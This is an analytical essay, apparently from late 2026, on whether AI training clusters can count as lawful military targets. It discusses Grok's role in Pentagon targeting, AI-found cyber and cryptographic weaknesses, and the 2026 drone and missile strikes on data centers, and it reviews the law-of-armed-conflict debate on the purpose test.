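The Justice Department's lawyers wrote that Grok, used through Maven, "enabled" the strikes. In the declaration as Spill quotes it, Stanley credited "MSS workflows", meaning everything people do with the Maven Smart System, and did not say when Grok was added. This matters because RUSI notes reports that Claude was helping with targeting in Maven during the same war. Fortune also reported xAI's classified deal only on the fourth day of the campaign. Grok may have been in use in Maven from the first hour, or it may have been added to a system that was already running well with another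 model.

Terrill adds that Stanley did not explain how military operators used Grok in combat. Summarizing reports for an analyst is very different from recommending what to bomb. There is also no estimate of how many targets the same officers would have struck without Grok. Jones, an expert Fortune interviewed, thought strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. That is some evidence that AI in general contributed, but it does not separate Grok's contribution from Claude's, or either of them from that of ten years of work on Maven.

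A count of targets also doesn't measure whether an army struck the right ones. On February 28 a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Nobody has shown that Grok or any other model chose the school. But if faster targeting produces more mistakes of this kind, the count of 2,000 overstates the military benefit.

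The department also had a reason to stress its dependence, since it was trying to stop a lawsuit. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* describes the security concerns as "indefinite". It adds that the government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice told the Mississippi Free Press (2026) that the case "isn't about national security" and that the government was protecting wealthy companies. The department's claim could still be true, but its motive to exaggerate is a reason to look at the details.

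The lawyers offered the fact that only three models could do classified work as evidence that Grok is scarce, but it also means that two other models could do that work. Their memorandum cites a June 2026 order in which the president complained that earlier administrations had "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors". If the department has followed that policy, losing Grok should be a manageable setback, and if it cannot do without Grok, it has the kind of dependency that the president complained about.

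Maven's top-secret work also needs only a small fraction of the computing available at Colossus 2. Terrill reports Stanley's figure that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day on the top-secret network. If the model performs 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, which is about right if it uses 500 billion of its weights at a time, the daily total is 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at its peak. At a tenth of that speed, it performs 8.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> a day, so about 230 chips could handle this work. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the work needs about 0.2% of the site's capacity.

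Other military uses of Grok would add to this, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes an October 12 brief in which xAI told an appeals court that without the turbines "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function". That may be true of the service xAI sells to millions of people, but even if the company lost most of its electricity, it could still power a few thousand chips, and it would presumably serve the Pentagon first.

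So the claim that the military needs a site of this size depends on training future versions. That claim is plausible, since a better model would presumably make a better Gov Model. But the harm would be a delay, perhaps a short one, because the permanent power plant was due within months of the filing.

Stanley's declaration supports a weaker claim than the claim that a training run is military because of its potential. xAI has a defense contract and the Pentagon already expects to use the next Grok, so a training run at Colossus 2 is military by intended use as well as by potential. Campus South has no such customer. The declaration shows that a commercial run can become part of a military supply chain once the army is a regular buyer, but not that a run is military when no army has asked for anything.

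Such a statement could affect a rival's fears, whatever its legal weight or accuracy. Lawyers wrote the argument for a judge in Mississippi, but officials in Beijing may read it quite differently. A foreign intelligence service could now quote the Pentagon's own AI chief on the military importance of this company's training. The same filing cites an executive order that commits the United States to "global AI dominance".

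### Abilities that nobody ordered

Grok became useful for targeting only after the Pentagon had put it into Maven. Some abilities need less work before a military can use them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, is good enough at hacking to interest any military cyber unit. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

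The explanation fits how reinforcement learning works. A model rewarded for repairing software has to learn to work out how a program fails, and an attacker needs the same skill to break in. A company could leave some of the most dangerous material out of training, but it could hardly produce an excellent programmer that understood nothing about security flaws.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Turning a commercial product into a weapon might therefore take little more than giving a military cyber unit permission to use a model without those safeguards. The unit would still need a way into the enemy's network and a plan for what to do there.

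The size of the gain is less certain. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. A seven-month lead could be very useful to a state at war, but it also suggests that other developers would have reached the same level within the year. This is therefore good evidence that general training can produce a military capability, but not that the advantage would last.

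The newest example is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They told the American government first, did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their techniques. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

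An intelligence service that could read its enemy's messages would have a large advantage in war. These weaknesses are probably still some way from allowing that, since the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much online finance. But the timing fits the potential claim unusually well, because the models were still in testing, no customer had them, and a rival watching from outside could not have known what they could do.

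The defense is also unusual because it already exists. Newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. Organizations that switch in time will deny an attacker most of the benefit, although one that has stored old messages may still be able to read them.

Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so destroying one company's cluster before its run finished would probably not have prevented the discovery. A rival has good reason to worry about what general training may produce, but it cannot easily tell which run will produce it, and stopping one run may achieve nothing.

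### Why armies adopt slowly

Several scholars doubt that a model's abilities turn into national power this quickly. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which has uses throughout an economy and changes many activities gradually. The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied this view to military power in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argues that AI is more like the combustion engine than a weapon, because the engine made tanks, trucks and aircraft possible but generals still had to work out how to use them.

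Horowitz's broader theory is that an armed force adopts an innovation readily if it can afford it and does not have to reorganize too much. AI would often require a lot of reorganization, because officers would have to decide which judgments to leave to a machine, retrain their staff and change who reports to whom. Horowitz also expects military AI that comes from the commercial sector to spread faster than AI that only armies develop, so the first army to have it would keep its advantage for less time.

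*Engines of Power* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, examines electricity and argues that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but after long delays, and that they favor countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Ding makes a similar argument about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his account, the United States overtook Britain partly by spreading new machinery through many industries and training many ordinary engineers, which did not require it to lead the world in science. If AI is similar, the country with the best training run could still lose to one that uses slightly older models more widely.

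Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain the delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and choosing targets is such a case.

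Project Maven's history supports the view that militaries adopt AI slowly. Google employees protested against the project in 2018, but officials did not credit it with a major role in a large air war until 2026. Slow adoption would also weaken the case for preventive war, because a shift in power spread over many years may never justify an attack. The declining state could use those years to improve its own forces.

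The theory works less well for abilities that a small team can use directly. An army must retrain thousands of people before AI changes how it supplies a division, but a cyber unit might need only a few dozen specialists and access to the model. A codebreaking agency is already organized to use a mathematical discovery. Most of the resistance that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from large institutions, while cyber units and codebreaking agencies are small and used to secrecy.

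Grok's quick entry into Maven is a second difficulty. Most of the slow work of adoption may need to be done only once, when a country builds the system and trains its officers. It can then add later models to the same system. If so, the long delay for models of the early 2020s will be much shorter for the next ones, at least in the American military. Future models might also speed up adoption by writing the connecting software, although they cannot make generals trust them.

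The evidence so far suggests that the general-purpose view is right about most of warfare but wrong about some of the parts a rival would fear most. The view is a good reason to doubt that the next frontier model will quickly give its owner a stronger army, but it is much less reassuring for a state whose secrets depend on old cryptography.

### One cluster and a nation's power

Even if a model would give its country a real military advantage, the country might not depend on the cluster training it. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more capability from the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some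 that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

Running at 40% of peak speed and doing nothing else, Colossus 2 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under three days, Stargate Abilene in about six days, and Huawei's much smaller campus at Horinger in about five weeks. Real runs would take longer, because no developer gives a whole site to one job and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. But a company that lost its best cluster could still train a model with this much compute in many other places.

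Better algorithms also partly make up for lost chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient every year. At that rate, a developer that lost half its computing would recover the loss in log 2 / log 6 of a year, or less than five months. The true delay would be longer, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips.

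According to Kaplan, computing is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic may need a modest amount for the final training run and far more for the trials that taught it how to do that run. In that case, the cluster would be valuable mainly for experiments, and destroying it would slow down the next several models more than the current one. The researchers would keep what they had already learned, which is in their heads and in copies of their code.

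Kaplan was describing one company, which has an interest in how governments measure its models. Other developers may use much more computing power for each run. If intelligence recursion begins, the largest sites will matter more than they do now, although the chips still would not all have to be in one place.

The effect of a loss also differs between the company and the country. The Decoder notes that xAI operates only one other major data center, Colossus 1, which Anthropic already rents. Losing Colossus 2 could therefore cost xAI its place among the leading developers. But New Carlisle, Prometheus and Abilene would still have the combined equivalent of about two million H100s, and the Pentagon would still have two other models for its classified networks.

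A country's future power is linked fairly strongly to its total stock of chips but only weakly to any one cluster. A rival that destroyed a single site would remove only some of the leader's computing power and none of its knowledge. If better methods are now the main source of progress, the rival would often gain more by stealing those methods, because a campus the size of Horinger is already large enough to use them.

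## What have belligerents said and done when they attacked data centers?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked commercial data centers in 2026. If states strike training clusters because of what the clusters may produce, these attackers' statements or choice of targets should show some sign of it. Officials often mislead in wartime, so the targets are probably better evidence than the statements.

### The Amazon sites in the Gulf

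On February 28, after American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. The next day its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, describes a devastating fire, power outages and further damage as firefighters fought the fire. People in the Emirates could not use many banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites were still not working normally on March 11. A drone that reportedly landed nearby damaged a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain. Iran may have narrowly missed the building or been aiming at something else.

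Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards wanted to find out "the role of these centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Just Security points out that it is hard to see how bombing a building would reveal that. Iran more likely attacked because it suspected, without being sure, that American or other enemy forces were using the sites.

The suspicion had some basis. The American military buys cloud computing from Amazon, and it reportedly used Claude, which relies heavily on Amazon's machines, during the same war. But nobody has shown publicly that any armed force used these sites. American rules require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on military premises unless an official approves an exception. If an armed force did use the Gulf sites, it probably ran AI models there rather than storing data, because computers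 close to the fighting respond faster.

In September Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" stored only at two of the damaged sites. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus in the Emirates that is part of OpenAI's Stargate program and was originally planned to cover ten square miles. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Reuters report of September 11, based on unnamed sources, that the Emirates was revising the plan after the Iranian attacks. If the attacks caused the revision, Iran affected the region's future computing capacity without hitting the campus. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and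 the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers on September 23. By October 8 it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, attacking some of them more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The strikes disrupted internet service and television broadcasts. Ukraine had stored critical data in allied European countries, which limited the harm, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

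Ukraine struck back on the night of October 7–8, when its drones started a fire at a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The data center belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI models. The whole site shut down. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal.

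At first it was unclear what Ukraine had meant to hit, because the data center occupies former premises of a machine-tool plant that also serves defense manufacturers, and the drones struck the plant's grounds. An accident became much less likely when drones hit Yandex's largest data center, in Kaluga, on October 9 and another in Vladimir on October 11. The Vladimir site housed the third supercomputer, Galushkin. Some reports say or imply that all three sites had supercomputers, but Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) places none at Kaluga.

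On October 14 Ukrainian drones attacked Balakovo, a city on the Volga where Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building what was meant to be its biggest data center. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that the site was planned to hold some 120,000 servers and be completed in early 2027. Photographs suggest that the drones damaged the building and a hangar about 200 meters away. The attack on the city also damaged homes and killed one person. Sberbank said that all its services were running normally, as one would expect with the site unfinished. Four days later Ukraine struck a data center in St. Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte.

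| Date in 2026 | Target | Damage | Stated reason | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two Amazon sites in the Emirates | Fires, long outages, lost data | To find out their military role | Not established |
| Early March | Amazon site in Bahrain | Probably indirect | Same as above, if intended | Not established |
| From September 23 | Sites of at least eight Ukrainian companies | Some destroyed, internet and TV outages | They handled military intelligence | Russia says so |
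| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown | Retaliation | Not established |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial shutdown | Retaliation | Not established |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown | Retaliation | Not established |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damaged building | Retaliation | Unfinished site |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Not disclosed | None specific to this strike | Not established |

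The Russian sites hit in October had about 11% of the country's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November 11 the companies had restored most services, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data.

The damage to AI training seems to have been smaller. In mid-October four computing specialists told the Russian science outlet T-invariant that they were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. The company cools its servers with outside air, so soot from the fires could have settled on the circuit boards and shorted them. Cleaning might have taken months, and replacing the chips might have taken years because of sanctions. But on October 26 Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed. The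 Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) adds that the company had moved them to safer places and would keep using them to train language models.

Yandex has an obvious reason to play down its losses, and nobody outside the company seems to have inspected the machines. But the specialists hadn't inspected them either, and based their view on the cooling system. If Yandex is telling the truth, Ukraine disabled both training sites and delayed training by weeks or perhaps months. That would be a poor result for an attacker whose main aim was to stop the next model.

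### What the attackers wanted

Iran and Russia both claimed that the data centers were giving their enemies military support at the time. This claim is easy to make because commercial data centers rarely publish customer lists, and their customers may well include an army. Russia's Defense Ministry weakened its case by calling the strikes "a forced digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’*, 2026), which sounds like a joke about civilians losing the internet. Some of the Ukrainian sites may still have handled intelligence, but the ministry's claim is not good evidence that they did.

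Ukraine's stated reason was retaliation. On the day of the Sasovo strike, President Volodymyr Zelensky said, "We hit back. I can't give you all the details." Kanchwala quotes a similar remark in *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, where Zelensky spoke of responding in "mirror-like fashion" without claiming the strikes. The timing supports this, since Ukraine hit Yandex about two weeks after Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers. But retaliation only explains why Ukraine chose data centers, and it could have had other reasons for picking Yandex's.

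Economic pressure is probably one of Ukraine's reasons for striking Yandex data centers. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the strikes as part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on. Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and the warehouses of the online retailers Wildberries and Ozon. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser in Zelensky's office, told the German broadcaster DW that stopping military goods from reaching the front was only one reason for attacking Wildberries' warehouses. Disrupting such a large company would also hurt its creditors, including Sberbank.

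Podolyak was talking about warehouses, but his reasoning applies at least as well to Yandex. Russians use it for payments, taxis, navigation and online storage, and many other companies run on its cloud. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reported persistent failures in payments and navigation. According to the Associated Press, arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed sessions. Russia's insistence on keeping all data in the country made the disruption worse, because companies could not easily keep copies abroad as Ukraine did.

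Russia probably also meant some of its strikes to put economic pressure on Ukraine. Its forces were attacking bridges, railroads, shops and warehouses in the same weeks, and Meduza reports that many people saw the data center strikes as part of the same effort to wear the country down. Iran could have expected its strikes on Amazon to frighten investors in the Gulf, although it did not give that as its reason.

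The remaining possibility is that an attacker wanted to prevent future AI capability. A Reuters report on the Ukrainian campaign, published by KSL as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, described the attacks as "appearing to target" Russia's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI. The journalist inferred this from the targets. According to the same report, Ukraine itself explained the attacks as retaliation.

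*Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers Disrupt Russia's Digital Core* (Rivera, 2026), an article on the news site CubaHeadlines, reports that Kyiv described the strikes as an effort to dismantle Russia's AI infrastructure and raise the economic cost of the war. If a Ukrainian official did say that, it would be the clearest statement of such a motive in any of these cases. But the claim does not match the remarks by Zelensky that larger outlets quoted, so it is weak evidence without confirmation.

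### Was any site struck for a future model?

The Yandex strikes come closer to this than the attacks on Amazon or on Ukrainian companies, because two of the sites were being used to train language models. Ukraine could easily have known about the training. Yandex had publicized its supercomputers for years, and in September employees at Sasovo had shown off their equipment and said where they worked.

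Still, Ukraine might have hit both supercomputer sites without caring about the supercomputers. The Associated Press says Yandex has six data centers, while Reuters and Antoniuk say five. If Ukraine had picked three at random, the chance of including both supercomputer sites would have been 20% with six data centers and 30% with five. Ukraine did not choose at random, but it presumably considered each site's size, distance and air defenses, any of which could have led it to the same three.

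The rest of the list also fits disruption better than an attempt to stop AI training. Kaluga was Yandex's largest data center, so it was an obvious target for causing outages. If it had no supercomputer, it was a strange target for stopping AI training. VKontakte's data center served a social network. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer was in Moscow and is not on the Associated Press's list of October targets, though that may be because Moscow was too well defended.

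The strike on Balakovo is harder to explain as only an attempt to disrupt payments, because an unfinished data center provides no services. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes a Sberbank data center in Russia* (2026) reports that Sberbank was building a supercomputer there, and that Russian state media had said it would be the country's largest. Sberbank also develops GigaChat, the main domestic rival to Yandex's model. Ukraine therefore had a plausible reason to prevent future training at Balakovo.

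But a future data center can be worth attacking for reasons unrelated to a future model. The state-controlled bank had spent years building the site and would have used much of it for ordinary business. Destroying it would have cost the bank a lot of money. The area also contains a power plant, an electricity grid facility and a railcar factory, so the data center may not have been the only target. Ukraine probably wanted to reduce what Russia could do later, as it did when it bombed refineries. The potential claim requires a more specific fear of what a trained model could do, and no Ukrainian official quoted in the main reports expressed one.

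Stargate UAE comes close for a different reason. Unlike the Russian sites, it was designed on the scale of the campuses that train and run frontier models, and Iran singled it out before it was complete. A state that feared American AI would have had few better targets within range of its drones. But Iran was fighting the United States and attacking the Emirates, so it had reason to threaten a famous American project there even if the site were only used to run chatbots. Iran's October warning is also evidence against a fear of future models, because it depended on whether the fighting resumed, not on what anyone trained, and it covered undersea cables as well as data centers.

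On this evidence, no attacker clearly struck a site because of what a model trained there might become. Balakovo is the most likely exception, since the strike could only affect what Russia could do later, and AI was a large part of the plan for the site. Ukraine may have had several motives and stated only the one its allies would find easiest to accept.

### Would the United States and China act the same way?

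The absence of a clear case is weaker evidence against the potential claim than it looks, because none of the countries whose data centers were hit was close to leading in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Sberbank estimates the gap at nine months at most, but that is hard to reconcile with its complaints about buying chips. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, which came out in 2020, and the most powerful of them ranks 101st in the world.

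In the model of preventive war, the expected shift in power, *qD*, was therefore close to zero. Nobody had much reason to think that the next YandexGPT would decide the war. Supporters and critics of MAIM would both have expected Ukraine to care more about payments and cloud services, so the 2026 attacks do little to settle their disagreement.

Attacking a data center also carried unusually little added risk. Ukraine and Russia had been at war for more than four years and were already bombing each other's refineries and power stations, so one more kind of target added little to the harm either side was suffering. A Chinese strike on a data center in Tennessee today would start a war between nuclear powers.

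Ukraine hit Russia's most important AI company even though Russia also has nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that an attack on a nuclear power's computing sites need not lead to nuclear war. But Russia had already put up with years of drone attacks on targets that mattered more to its army and its budget. The United States has no such history with China, so American leaders might react far more strongly to a first attack on their own territory.

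Data centers are large, fixed and full of flammable equipment, and the Associated Press notes that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. Russia could not defend all of its sites, and Yandex had practiced for the loss of one data center but not three. American campuses are at least as big and no easier to hide, but they are much farther from any likely attacker. A state without long-range missiles would have to rely on sabotage, cyberattacks or drones launched from nearby.

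The attacks may matter most because they change what governments regard as normal. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney could argue that states would hesitate to bomb a data center because it was so abnormal. Since then, three governments have bombed data centers within eight months, and two of them presented it as an ordinary part of war. If China and the United States went to war with each other, both would probably now expect data centers to be targets. That still doesn't give either of them a reason to start a war over a training run.

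## When does the law of armed conflict allow an attack on a training cluster?

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight and binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so a court could judge a wartime strike on Campus South without first deciding who was right to go to war. The law divides objects into military objectives, which an enemy may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. It has no middle category for places that are merely important, so a training cluster must be one or the other at the moment of the attack.

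### The definition and whom it binds

The standard definition of a military objective is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. To qualify, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

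*The Birth and Life of the Definition of Military Objectives* (Benvenisti, 2022) traces the definition's wording to a 1969 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers. The West German law professor who wrote the resolution was mainly worried about guerrilla warfare, so the history offers little guidance on data centers.

China, Russia and Ukraine have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. It generally applies as a treaty only between states that have joined. It governs Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centers, but a Chinese strike on an American cluster would fall under customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding.

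This makes less difference than one might expect, because the customary definition is much the same and binds every state, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, took the same view in 2000 when it reviewed NATO's bombing of Serbia. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also follows the Protocol's wording closely, and most of the disagreement is about what that wording means.

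### Nature, location and use

An object is military by nature if it contributes to military action because of what it is. Dinstein's *Legitimate Military Objectives Under the Current Jus in Bello* lists warships, barracks and arms factories, and notes that barracks remain a target even when empty. A training cluster does not fit easily on such a list, because the same chips could train a chatbot, a weather model or a missile guidance system.

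Location matters if a cluster stands inside a military base or on ground that an army needs to hold. Campus South does neither.

In this definition, "use" means present use. Paris taxis became military objectives only when the French army requisitioned them in September 1914 to carry troops to the Marne. Campus North is in a similar position while the army uses it to plan supply routes. Just Security treats processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and running military AI as clear examples of an effective contribution, and considers this half of the definition fairly easy to meet.

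Training can be a present use too. Just Security includes training and updating military AI among the activities that can make a data center a target. It excludes attacking a data center for having trained a model that the army has already deployed. Once the army has its own copy, bombing the data center doesn't deprive it of the model. The important distinction is therefore between work the army still needs from the site and work that is finished, and training can be either.

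### When a future use counts

The army is not using Campus South, so the case for attacking it depends on the purpose test. The official commentary on the Protocol, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains purpose as an object's "intended future use". Dinstein gives the example of a luxury liner that a government openly plans to turn into a troop ship when it mobilizes. The enemy may attack the liner at the outbreak of war, before any soldier has boarded, provided it is no longer carrying passengers.

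Most intentions are harder to determine. In 1944 the Allies bombed the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy, partly because it would have made such a good observation post that they wrongly assumed the German army must be using it. Dinstein does not accept that the abbey was a military objective, because purpose depends on "intentions known to guide the adversary" and not on a worst-case scenario. The potential claim resembles the Allies' reasoning, since it also treats the value a place would have for an enemy as enough to count it as military.

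Dinstein is less strict about industry. A steelworks that has sold only to civilians may switch to war production, and a toy factory may start making electronics for precision munitions. Dinstein adds that almost any computer hardware or software could become central to a war effort, and objects to automatically excluding any industrial plant from the list of targets, which does not mean that every plant is a target. Dinstein also regards most bridges and oil installations as targets, largely regardless of who is using them at the moment. Potential military use seems to count when an object's military value is obvious and an army could take it over almost immediately.

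The American manual's wording is even wider. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026), Mark Lattimer, who runs the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, points out that the manual refers to "intended or possible use in the future". Nearly every large data center has a possible military use, so those words alone would come close to making the potential claim part of American doctrine. But the manual also requires an advantage that is more than speculative.

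### Two readings of the purpose test

Just Security reads the test narrowly. An armed force must already be using the data center or be almost certain to use it. A contract between an army and a cloud company does not settle this, because the answer depends on the service that the particular site performs.

Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, law professors at the US Military Academy, read it more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), which draws on their article in the *Military Law and Law of War Review*. They think a data center may qualify as a military objective before any armed force has used it. Either a contract for military use of the equipment or ownership of the equipment can be a sufficient sign of what the enemy intends. The equipment's special capability may also be enough. An army short of computing power could turn to exceptionally fast computers for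 its battlefield simulations, so an enemy might be entitled to attack those computers before the army uses them.

The disagreement about contracts is smaller than it looks. Amazon has more than 900 data centers, so the Pentagon's cloud agreement with the company is almost no evidence of military use at any one of them. A contract to run the army's models in a named building from next March would be much better evidence. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are generally stricter about attacks on data centers, but they accept that a site may meet the purpose test if it is "explicitly contracted to host future military AI". Under Just Security's standard, such a contract could also count as evidence that military use was nearly certain.

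The two readings differ most on capability. Alcala and Nasu cite El Capitan, a supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons for the American government. It is a poor test of their theory because it is in a government laboratory and already does military work. A better test would be a private cluster of equal power that trains chatbots. They also argue that states have long attacked oil refineries and similar infrastructure for their latent military potential. But a refinery's military value is easy to predict because every army burns fuel, and it is much harder to predict what an army would do with a half-trained model. The comparison therefore suits the training run less well than the chips at Campus South, which could run the army's existing model fairly soon.

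Alcala and Nasu reject any presumption that data centers are targets, and they think that even very valuable computers may not qualify if the enemy has several alternatives. They are stricter here than Just Security, which holds that destroying one of several data centers with the same military data still offers a definite advantage, though a smaller one. A developer that has saved its weights elsewhere and can rent another cluster might therefore get more protection under Alcala and Nasu's reading, even though it is supposedly the broader one.

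### Doubt and speculation

Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, if an attacker doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a place of worship, home or school, is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The provision mentions present use but not purpose, so an attacker could argue that the presumption doesn't apply to a judgment about future use.

That argument would not help an attacker much. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) stresses the separate duty to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it. It also extends the civilian presumption to intended use, so a facility counts as civilian if the attacker lacks enough information about either its current or its intended use.

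American policy has moved in the same direction. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to reject any presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) reports that an update on July 31, 2023 introduced one. Even the older version barred attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about an object's current status.

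The law does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. Just Security suggests that the answer depends partly on the value of the target and partly on the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. This weighing applies to uncertainty about facts, such as whether an army is using a building, and does not remove the separate requirement that the advantage be definite. Someone who believes the potential claim therefore cannot use it to argue, as in the earlier model of preventive war, that a large enough shift in power justifies an attack even if the shift is unlikely.

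According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the International Criminal Court held in the 2014 Katanga case that the military advantage from an attack cannot be "indeterminate or potential". The American manual also requires a concrete and perceptible advantage, but the advantage need not be immediate. An attacker may therefore bomb a factory whose tanks will reach the front in six months. The delay is acceptable because the attacker knows what a tank does and that the army wants it.

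The attacker has to guess much more about an ordinary frontier run. Destroying the cluster brings a military advantage only if the run would otherwise succeed, the model would be militarily useful, the army would get it in time to affect the fighting, and losing the cluster would delay all this. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 24%. The law sets no numerical threshold, but a commander who expected three in four such strikes to gain nothing would have trouble calling the advantage definite.

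The advantage must also be military. Dinstein thinks that changing an enemy's attitude in negotiations does not count. A state's fear of being dominated ten years from now does not qualify either, because the definition concerns the circumstances at the time of the attack. The state would also have to show how destroying the cluster would affect its enemy's operations in the present war. Much of what a rival fears about Campus South is therefore irrelevant to whether it may lawfully bomb the site.

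### The war-sustaining doctrine

The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations widens the definition. It replaces "military action" with war-fighting or war-sustaining capability, and it permits attacks on economic targets that indirectly but effectively support the enemy's ability to fight. Its example is the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the American Civil War. Cotton sales paid for almost all Confederate arms. According to the ICTY committee, W. Hays Parks, a US Army legal adviser, criticized the Protocol's definition for giving too little weight to such targets, including export industries.

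Dinstein considers the link between exports and military action too remote. If cotton is a target, so are the coffee beans or bananas of a country that depends on selling them, and the same reasoning would eventually make almost every civilian activity a target. The San Remo Manual, a 1995 restatement of the law of naval warfare, omits the phrase because its drafters rejected an attempt to include it.

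The war-sustaining doctrine fits Campus North better than Campus South. If AI services brought in much of a country's export income, a state that accepted the cotton example could apply it to North, which has paying customers. South earns nothing until its model is finished, and for now it uses money and electricity that the government might prefer to use for the war. To justify attacking South, an attacker would have to combine the doctrine with the manual's phrase about possible future use. Almost any large cluster would then be a target, and the United States, which has most of the largest ones, would have the most to lose if an enemy adopted the American doctrine.

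### Weapons laboratories as targets

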